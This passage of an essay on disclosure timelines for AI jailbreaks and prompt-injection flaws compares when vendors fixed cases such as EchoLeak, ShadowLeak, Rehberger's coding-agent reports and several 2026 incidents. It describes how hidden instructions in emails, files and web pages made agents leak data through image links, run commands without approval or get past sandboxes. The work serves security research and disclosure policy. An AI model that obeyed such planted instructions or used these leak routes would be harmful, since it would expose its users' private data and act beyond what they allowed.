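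The habit made sense at first because researchers were often studying weaknesses in general training algorithms. These algorithms have no owner to notify, and nobody had a list of the products that used each one. But someone who finds a jailbreak that works on named commercial models knows which companies to tell.

Zou and colleagues did tell the companies, though only briefly, and they carefully defended publishing the research in full. They argued that the technique was straightforward, that similar ones had already appeared, and that any dedicated team would eventually have found it. They expected little additional harm for the time being because people were already widely sharing hand-written jailbreaks. *Adversarial Attacks on Aligned LLMs*, a set of slides by Wang, Zou and colleagues, adds that the researchers wanted to raise awareness before companies rushed to release AI agents that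 browse the web and act on their own.

Much of this argument was persuasive in 2023. Kolter conceded that a chatbot's hotwiring tutorial, which probably didn't work, was "just not that big a deal". But the argument depended on the models being fairly harmless, and Zou and colleagues themselves expected the risks to grow. The argument is much weaker now that a model with its safeguards disabled can take over a simulated company network.

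The argument that others would find the technique anyway has proved stronger, but it justifies a short wait more than immediate publication. Even if another team is only a month behind, the developers can use that month to respond. CERT/CC's note shows that raising awareness doesn't require publishing working prompts.

Researchers may also skip the warning because they expect no answer. Shen and colleagues reported their findings to OpenAI and four other organisations, but only LMSYS had acknowledged the report by the time they submitted their paper. A report is still worth sending, because a company can block a jailbreak without writing back, but the lack of replies is a good reason not to wait indefinitely for one.

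The best argument for publishing a method is that other people need it to build and test defences. Peng and colleagues needed known jailbreaks for their experiment on rapid repairs, and Piet and colleagues used the suffix attack to check whether their system could catch an unfamiliar attack. Publication also lets outsiders test new products quickly. Kolter's team tried the attack on Llama Guard, Meta's filter for detecting unsafe content, on the day it came out, and found a string that made it label anything as safe.

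Defenders would still have got these benefits if Zou and colleagues had given the companies sixty days' notice before publishing. The companies would have had ample time to block the strings printed in the paper. Judging by Kolter's demonstration in December, though, OpenAI would still not have stopped the method.

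## Prompt-injection flaws: report and fix dates from EchoLeak to 2026

People who report prompt injections are often allowed to publish the dates, and many end their write-ups with a timeline. Sixteen reports from 2025 and 2026 have dates good enough to compare. Vendors fixed nine of the flaws within sixty days and took longer to fix two others. The remaining five were still unfixed when the finders published, 81 to 122 days after reporting them.

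### EchoLeak

Microsoft 365 Copilot is an assistant that can read its user's emails and company files. In January 2025, the security company Aim Security discovered a flaw, EchoLeak, that let a stranger make Copilot leak this material by sending the user one email, and reported it to Microsoft the same month. The paper *EchoLeak* (Reddy and Gujral, 2025) reconstructs the attack and the fix.

The email looked like ordinary business correspondence with instructions for a human reader, so Microsoft's filter for prompt injections missed it. The attack began when the user asked Copilot a question that led it to retrieve the email along with confidential documents. Copilot then followed the email's instructions and put confidential details into the web address of an image in its answer. The user's app loaded the image automatically, which sent the address and the data in it to the attacker. Microsoft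 blocked images from unapproved sites, but the attack got round this by sending the request through an approved Microsoft service.

Microsoft had started repairs by April and deployed the fix on its own servers in May, so customers had nothing to install. Reddy and Gujral give only the months of the report and the fix, so the fix took between 90 days (31 January to 1 May) and 150 days (1 January to 31 May). Aim published on 11 June. It waited to publish until Microsoft had dealt with all the risks, according to The Decoder's *Microsoft struggled with critical Copilot vulnerability for months*.

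The changes Reddy and Gujral describe are to the software around the model. Copilot now removes certain links and embedded images from outside content, and Microsoft reportedly added options to prevent Copilot from accessing external messages in some contexts. These changes block parts of the route the data took, but they don't make the model better at recognising instructions it should ignore.

With a sixty-day window, Aim would have published by 1 April, at least a month before the fix. Companies could then have cut Copilot off from outside email, but attackers would also have learned about a flaw that Microsoft scored 9.3 out of 10 for severity. 0DIN's 120-day window for application flaws would have ended in May, at about the time of the fix.

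*Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) reports that Microsoft knew of no attacks on customers, so the long wait may have done no harm. But outsiders can't check that, and for at least three months customers used a product with a serious flaw they could have avoided if they had known about it.

### ShadowLeak

Deep Research is a ChatGPT feature that spends up to half an hour gathering information from the web and, if the user allows it, from their email. The security company Radware found that hidden text in an email could make the agent send private information to an attacker. In the demonstration, the text told the agent to find an employee's name and address in the inbox and open a URL containing them. The agent refused early versions of the text, but the final version worked every time in repeated tests.

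Unlike EchoLeak, which sent data out through the user's own app, ShadowLeak sent it from OpenAI's servers, so a company that monitored its employees' computers would have seen nothing unusual.

Radware's *ShadowLeak* gives the dates for a flaw in ChatGPT's Deep Research agent. Radware reported the flaw on 18 June 2025 through Bugcrowd, a bug-reporting platform, and sent a more reliable version of the attack the next day. OpenAI fixed the flaw in early August without telling Radware, 44 to 53 days after the report if "early" means the first ten days of the month. OpenAI acknowledged the flaw and marked it resolved on 3 September, 77 days after the report. The case was public by 18 September, the date of the OECD's *Zero-Click Vulnerability in ChatGPT Deep Research Agent Enables Gmail Data Theft* (2025).

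Users didn't have to install anything. Radware doesn't say which component OpenAI changed. It had noticed that ChatGPT limited which sites it would load images from, but found no comparable limit on which sites the agent could open, so adding one would have been an obvious fix.

A sixty-day window would have closed on 17 August, after OpenAI had fixed the flaw but before it had confirmed the fix. Radware could check for itself by retrying the attack, and SecurityWeek reports that Radware confirmed the attack no longer worked. Radware also told SecurityWeek that it thought there was still plenty of scope for similar attacks.

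### Rehberger's August 2025 series

In August 2025, the independent security researcher Johann Rehberger published 29 posts on his blog, Embrace The Red, all listed in its *Wrap Up*. Most describe flaws in coding agents, which read a project's files, write code and run commands. An attacker who hides instructions in one of those files may be able to steal passwords or take over the programmer's computer. Rehberger had first reported the flaws privately to the vendors. Some fixed them within days, while others ignored him for months, he wrote in his post *The Month of AI Bugs 2025* (2025).

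The table covers the reports with confirmed dates. Publication dates after 15 August are estimated by assuming that Rehberger kept to one post a day. All dates are in 2025.

| Product and flaw | Reported | Fixed | Published | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code (Anthropic), data leak | 26 May | 6 June | 11 August | Fixed in 11 days |
| Amp (Sourcegraph), hidden text and data leak | 14 June | No exact date | 16 and 17 August | Fixed "quickly" |
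| GitHub Copilot (Microsoft), running commands | 29 June | By 12 August | 12 August | Fixed within 44 days |
| Amp, running commands | Early July | A few days later | 5 August | Fixed in a few days |
| Amazon Q, running commands | 4 July | 17 July | 19 August | Fixed in 13 days |
| Amazon Q, data leak | 5 July | 29 July | 18 August | Fixed in 24 days |
| Kiro (Amazon), running commands | 15 July | 1 August | 26 August | Fixed in 17 days |
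| OpenHands, running malware | 13 March | No confirmed date | 10 August | Company published safety advice on 14 August |
| Devin (Cognition), several flaws | 6 April | Not fixed | 6 to 8 August | Acknowledged, then no answers for 122 days |
| Jules (Google), data leak | 21 May | Not fully fixed | 13 August | Still open after 84 days |
| Jules, hidden text | 26 May | Not fixed | 15 August | Still open after 81 days |
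| Cline, data leak | 29 May | Not fixed | 27 August | Nobody assessed the report in 90 days |
| Windsurf, several flaws | 30 May | Not fixed | 21 to 23 August | Acknowledged, then no answers for 83 days |

The fix dates for Amazon's products come from AWS's *Amazon Q Developer and Kiro* (2025), a bulletin from Amazon's cloud division. The bulletin gives 1 August for Kiro, while Rehberger gives 5 August. The date for GitHub Copilot is the day the CVE record appeared, according to Positive Technologies' *PT-2025-32853* (2025), so the fix may have come earlier. The status of the unfixed flaws comes from Rehberger.

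Every dated fix took 44 days or less, and every unfixed flaw had been open for at least 81 days. This matches the pattern Michael Catanzaro described at GNOME, where flaws were either fixed within weeks or still unfixed after 90 days.

The difficulty of the repair doesn't explain all of this difference. Amp and Cline had much the same flaw, in which the agent displayed an image from an untrusted site and leaked data in the image's address. Embrace The Red's *Data Exfiltration via Image Rendering Fixed in Amp Code* reports that Sourcegraph quickly fixed the flaw in Amp. Nobody at Cline seemed to be reading security reports. After 35 days, Rehberger opened a public ticket to point this out, and the project closed it the same day without discussing a fix, according to Embrace The Red's *Cline*. Mindgard's *Cline Bot AI Coding Agent Data Exfiltration via Prompt Injection and DNS* (2025) describes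 another leak in Cline, which Mindgard reported on 27 August and published on 18 November.

Rehberger waited 83 days before he started publishing about Windsurf, and the company contacted him the day before his second post, according to Embrace The Red's *Windsurf*. It promised to work on fixes but gave no date. HiddenLayer reported a data leak to Windsurf on 1 August, followed up on 14 August and heard nothing. HiddenLayer (2025) published on 17 October, 77 days after the report. HiddenLayer's present policy would have allowed publication after 60 days, or 45 if the vendor did not respond.

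Rehberger left the working instructions out of his posts on Windsurf's data leaks and on Cline because the flaws were still open.

The hidden-text flaw in Jules could have been fixed in either the model or the app. Some models follow instructions written in characters that people can't see on screen. Rehberger reported this behaviour in Google's Gemini models on 22 February 2024, and Google accepted it as a valid bug. It was still unfixed 540 days later, when he published Embrace The Red's *Google Jules is Vulnerable To Invisible Prompt Injection*. Sourcegraph fixed the same problem in Amp by cleaning the text before the model read it. OpenAI seems to be the only major developer that filters these characters for everyone who builds on its models, according to Embrace The Red's *Amp Code*. A finder should therefore report this kind of flaw to both the model's developer and the app's maker,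 and record how long each takes to fix it.

### Cases from 2026

Pillar Security, a company that tests AI systems, reported a flaw in Google's coding tool Antigravity on 6 January 2026. Google patched it on 28 February, 53 days later, and paid a bounty, according to Pillar's timeline, which CyberScoop published. The flaw let hidden instructions run code even in Secure Mode, the setting a cautious user would choose, because Secure Mode never checked the call the attack used.

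Antigravity also let attackers send data out through a tool for reading web pages, according to Embrace The Red's *Antigravity Grounded! Security Vulnerabilities in Google's Latest IDE*. In May 2025, Rehberger had reported the same kind of data leak in Windsurf, which has a tool with the same name.

Anthropic says it fixed a flaw in Claude Code before it received the finder's report. The flaw let data get past a sandbox, a barrier that limits which sites the program can contact, and had existed since the sandbox became generally available on 20 October 2025. ThaiCERT's *Anthropic Patches Claude Code Vulnerability That Could Bypass Sandbox Restrictions* reports that Anthropic posted the fix publicly on 27 March 2026 and released it four days later. Measured from the private report, the time to fix is therefore zero or less, although the flaw was in the product for 162 days. Anthropic didn't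 request a CVE number or mention the flaw in its release notes. SecurityWeek's *Anthropic Silently Patches Claude Code Sandbox Bypass* reports that the researcher Aonan Guan complained that this was a silent patch.

Anthropic also said it already knew about a leak that researchers found in Claude's web-reading tool, and it paid them no bounty. The researchers had extracted a user's name, home city and employer. Willison (2026) reported in July that Anthropic had closed the leak by stopping the tool from following links in pages it had fetched.

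That month, Intezer (2026), a security company, showed that hidden text on a web page could make Kiro rewrite its own settings and run an attacker's code without the user's approval. Rehberger had reported nearly the same problem a year earlier, and AWS had responded by adding a confirmation step in Supervised mode, one of Kiro's two modes. The table correctly lists that fix as taking 17 days, but the fix didn't prevent Intezer's attack.

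In May 2026, Willison (2026) described a leak in Microsoft's Copilot Cowork, an agent that could email its own user without approval. Hidden instructions could make the agent send the user a message containing images, which could carry data to an attacker when the user opened the message. EchoLeak had also sent data out through an image.

### How many flaws vendors fixed, and how fast

Eleven of the sixteen comparable reports are from Rehberger's table. The calculation leaves out OpenHands and Amp's June report because neither has a confirmed fix date. EchoLeak, ShadowLeak and Antigravity bring the total to fourteen.

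The other two are from 2025. The code editor Cursor received a patch one day after Aim's researchers reported a flaw on 7 July, according to CyberScoop. Noma Security told Google in June about GeminiJack, a data leak in Gemini Enterprise, and SC Media reports that they resolved it by November. A November fix would have taken at least 124 days.

| Time since the report | Fixed, out of the 11 flaws with a fix | Fixed, out of all 16 |
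|---|---|---|
| 30 days | 6 (55%) | 6 (38%) |
| 60 days | 9 (82%) | 9 (56%) |
| 90 days | 9 (82%) | At least 9 (56%) |
| 120 days | 9 or 10 | At least 9 |
| Median | 24 days | About 50 days |

Vendors supplied the fix dates for Claude Code, Copilot and Amazon's products, and the finders supplied the rest. The count is "9 or 10" because EchoLeak was fixed within 90 days only if Aim reported it on January 31 and Microsoft fixed it on May 1. The last column gives minimums for 90 and 120 days because Google, Windsurf or Cline may have fixed a flaw soon after Rehberger published.

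The median of 24 days leaves out five flaws that vendors had not fixed. Nobody knows how long those flaws eventually took to fix, but each had already lasted at least 81 days, so all five fall above the median when they are included. The median of all sixteen reports is halfway between the eighth and ninth fastest, which are ShadowLeak, at 44 to 53 days, and Antigravity, at 53. That makes it about 50 days, roughly double the figure for fixed flaws alone.

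ShadowLeak's fix date is disputed. If its time to fix ended when OpenAI marked the flaw resolved, on day 77, the eighth and ninth fastest times would be 53 and 77 days, and the median would rise to 65. The median for fixed flaws alone would still be 24 days.

These sixteen reports are also a poor sample of all prompt-injection flaws. Researchers tend to publish striking cases in well-known products, and eleven of the reports come from one person. Vendors also make many fixes without any public record. OpenAI didn't even tell ShadowLeak's finder that it had fixed the flaw, and the Claude Code sandbox flaw got attention only because Guan wrote about it. If vendors quietly fixed ten other flaws within 30 days, including them would bring the median below 30 days.

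The published cases could also understate fix times, because some researchers never publish a report that a vendor ignores. Adding ten flaws that stayed open for over 80 days would raise the median above 80. The figures therefore describe the published cases fairly but don't show how long the next reported flaw will take to fix.

They also leave out the time a finder spends looking for someone to report the flaw to. Tenable, a security company, first asked GitHub for a contact on 9 July 2025 about a flaw in Copilot Chat. It couldn't use the bounty platform GitHub required, and was still looking for the right address on 6 August, according to Tenable's *Github Copilot Chat Prompt Injection via Filename*. When Rehberger emailed an address on the Amazon project's page, Amazon sent him to a reporting programme that didn't yet cover its AI products.

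### Why a quick repair leaves the weakness in place

Most of the quick fixes changed what the agent could do without the user's approval. Amazon Q ran certain commands automatically because its programmers had classed them as read-only, but one of them could also start other programs. As far as Rehberger could tell, AWS made that command require the user's approval. Embrace The Red's *Amazon Q Developer* dates the fix to 13 days after the report. Claude Code had a similar list of pre-approved commands, some of which could send data out, and Rehberger advised Anthropic to remove those.

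Other fixes blocked the route through which data leaked, as Anthropic's did for its web-reading tool, or removed a feature altogether. Cline used an AI agent to sort the problem reports posted on its public project page. Anyone with a GitHub account could post one, and the agent could run commands. According to Khan's *Clinejection*, Cline has since removed the agent.

Tenable reported a flaw in Gemini that exposed details Gemini had stored about its user. Google fixed it by rolling back to an earlier version of the model.

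None of these changes gives a model a reliable way to tell instructions from data. The model receives both the user's request and the contents of an email or web page as text, and it may treat any of it as an instruction. Reddy and Gujral contrast this with database attacks, which programmers can prevent by checking that each input has the expected form; an email has no fixed form to check. In Embrace The Red's *Hijacking Windsurf*, Rehberger concludes that prompt injection has no fix that works every time, so protection must come from limiting what happens after the model answers.

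Better models help, but not enough to make those limits unnecessary. Michael Stepankin, a researcher at GitHub, found that Claude Sonnet 4 resisted test attacks best but that he could still reliably trick it, according to The Stack. In 2026, the AI Now Institute built an attack that worked on newer models, including Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5. When a user asked Claude Code or OpenAI's Codex to check somebody else's software for flaws, the attack ran code on the user's computer.

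Limits also make the agent less useful. Writing for OpenHands, Brennan explains in *Mitigating Prompt Injection Attacks in Software Agents* (2025) that a tool for fetching web pages exposes the agent to hostile text and also gives it a way to send data out. Blocking the tool would stop many attacks, but the agent could no longer look things up. Willison suggests in *The Summer of Johann* (2025) that many of the flaws in Rehberger's series stayed open because fixing them would have made the products much less useful.

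That explanation is plausible for Devin, which had unrestricted internet access by default. In Embrace The Red's *How Devin AI Can Leak Your Secrets via Multiple Means*, Rehberger recommended restricting that access, but doing so would interfere with much of what people use Devin for. The explanation is weaker for Cline and for one of Windsurf's leaks, which could be fixed by stopping the agent from loading images from unknown sites. Few programmers would miss those images, and Sourcegraph had already fixed the same problem in Amp.

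A vendor and a finder can therefore agree on a short deadline for blocking a particular attack route, such as an image or an unapproved command. If they agree to delay disclosure until the agent can no longer be hijacked, they may never disclose the flaw.

### Whether the behaviour is a flaw at all

Some vendors fix a reported problem but dispute that it was a vulnerability. After patching the Amazon Q flaw, Amazon asked Rehberger to delay publication for four weeks so that it could assign a CVE number. It then refused to assign one because the attack "first requires system compromise". Rehberger replied that he didn't understand this objection. His demonstration only required a programmer to ask Amazon Q to explain a file containing the attacker's instructions.

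AWS made a more reasonable argument in the bulletin it eventually published on 7 October, which said that the attack needed an open chat session and "intentional access to a malicious file". This is accurate, but the programmer would not know that the file was malicious. The AI Now Institute points out that checking unfamiliar code is a normal use of these tools.

The disagreement affected customers because they had to update the software on their own computers. AWS published its bulletin 82 days after the first fix. Until then, people who hadn't updated had to learn about the flaw from Rehberger's blog. Anthropic handled this better with the flaw Rehberger found in Claude Code. Claude Code updates itself by default, and Anthropic's CVE record, GCVE's *CVE-2025-55284* (2025), lists the affected versions.

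After Tenable reported the Copilot Chat attack, the vendor said it would not release a fix. It considered the attack the responsibility of Workspace Trust, a feature that asks users whether they trust a project's files. The vendor has a point, since opening a stranger's project has always involved some risk. Tenable also acknowledges that the attacker must either add more files to the project or get the victim to approve more actions by mistake. But users who trust a project enough to open it haven't necessarily agreed to let an assistant follow instructions in its file names.

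Straiker, a company that secures AI agents, used Microsoft's own severity rules to answer this kind of objection when writing about Cursor, where hidden instructions could misuse a built-in remote-access feature. Under those rules, opening a file doesn't count as extensive user interaction, and if a flaw becomes more serious when combined with a feature that works as designed, the vendor should use the higher rating. By that reasoning, a vendor can't dismiss an attack just because each feature involved works as designed.

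When a vendor refuses to fix a flaw, the finder at least knows there is no fix to wait for. Users can still avoid untrusted projects or turn features off, so it is usually right to publish quickly, with enough detail for them to recognise the danger. A vendor that would rather keep the flaw private needs to offer a fix and a date for it.

Vendors also change their minds. Anthropic first classified a data leak that Rehberger had reported as a "model safety issue", which put it outside the security bounty, and advised users to watch Claude and stop it if it behaved unexpectedly. It later accepted that such leaks were in scope, according to TechRadar's *Claude can be tricked into sending your private company data to hackers*. Tenable reported a Gemini leak to Google on 4 April 2025. Google classified it as an "abuse risk" the next day, but still sent it to the product team on 8 April and paid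 a bounty on 10 April.
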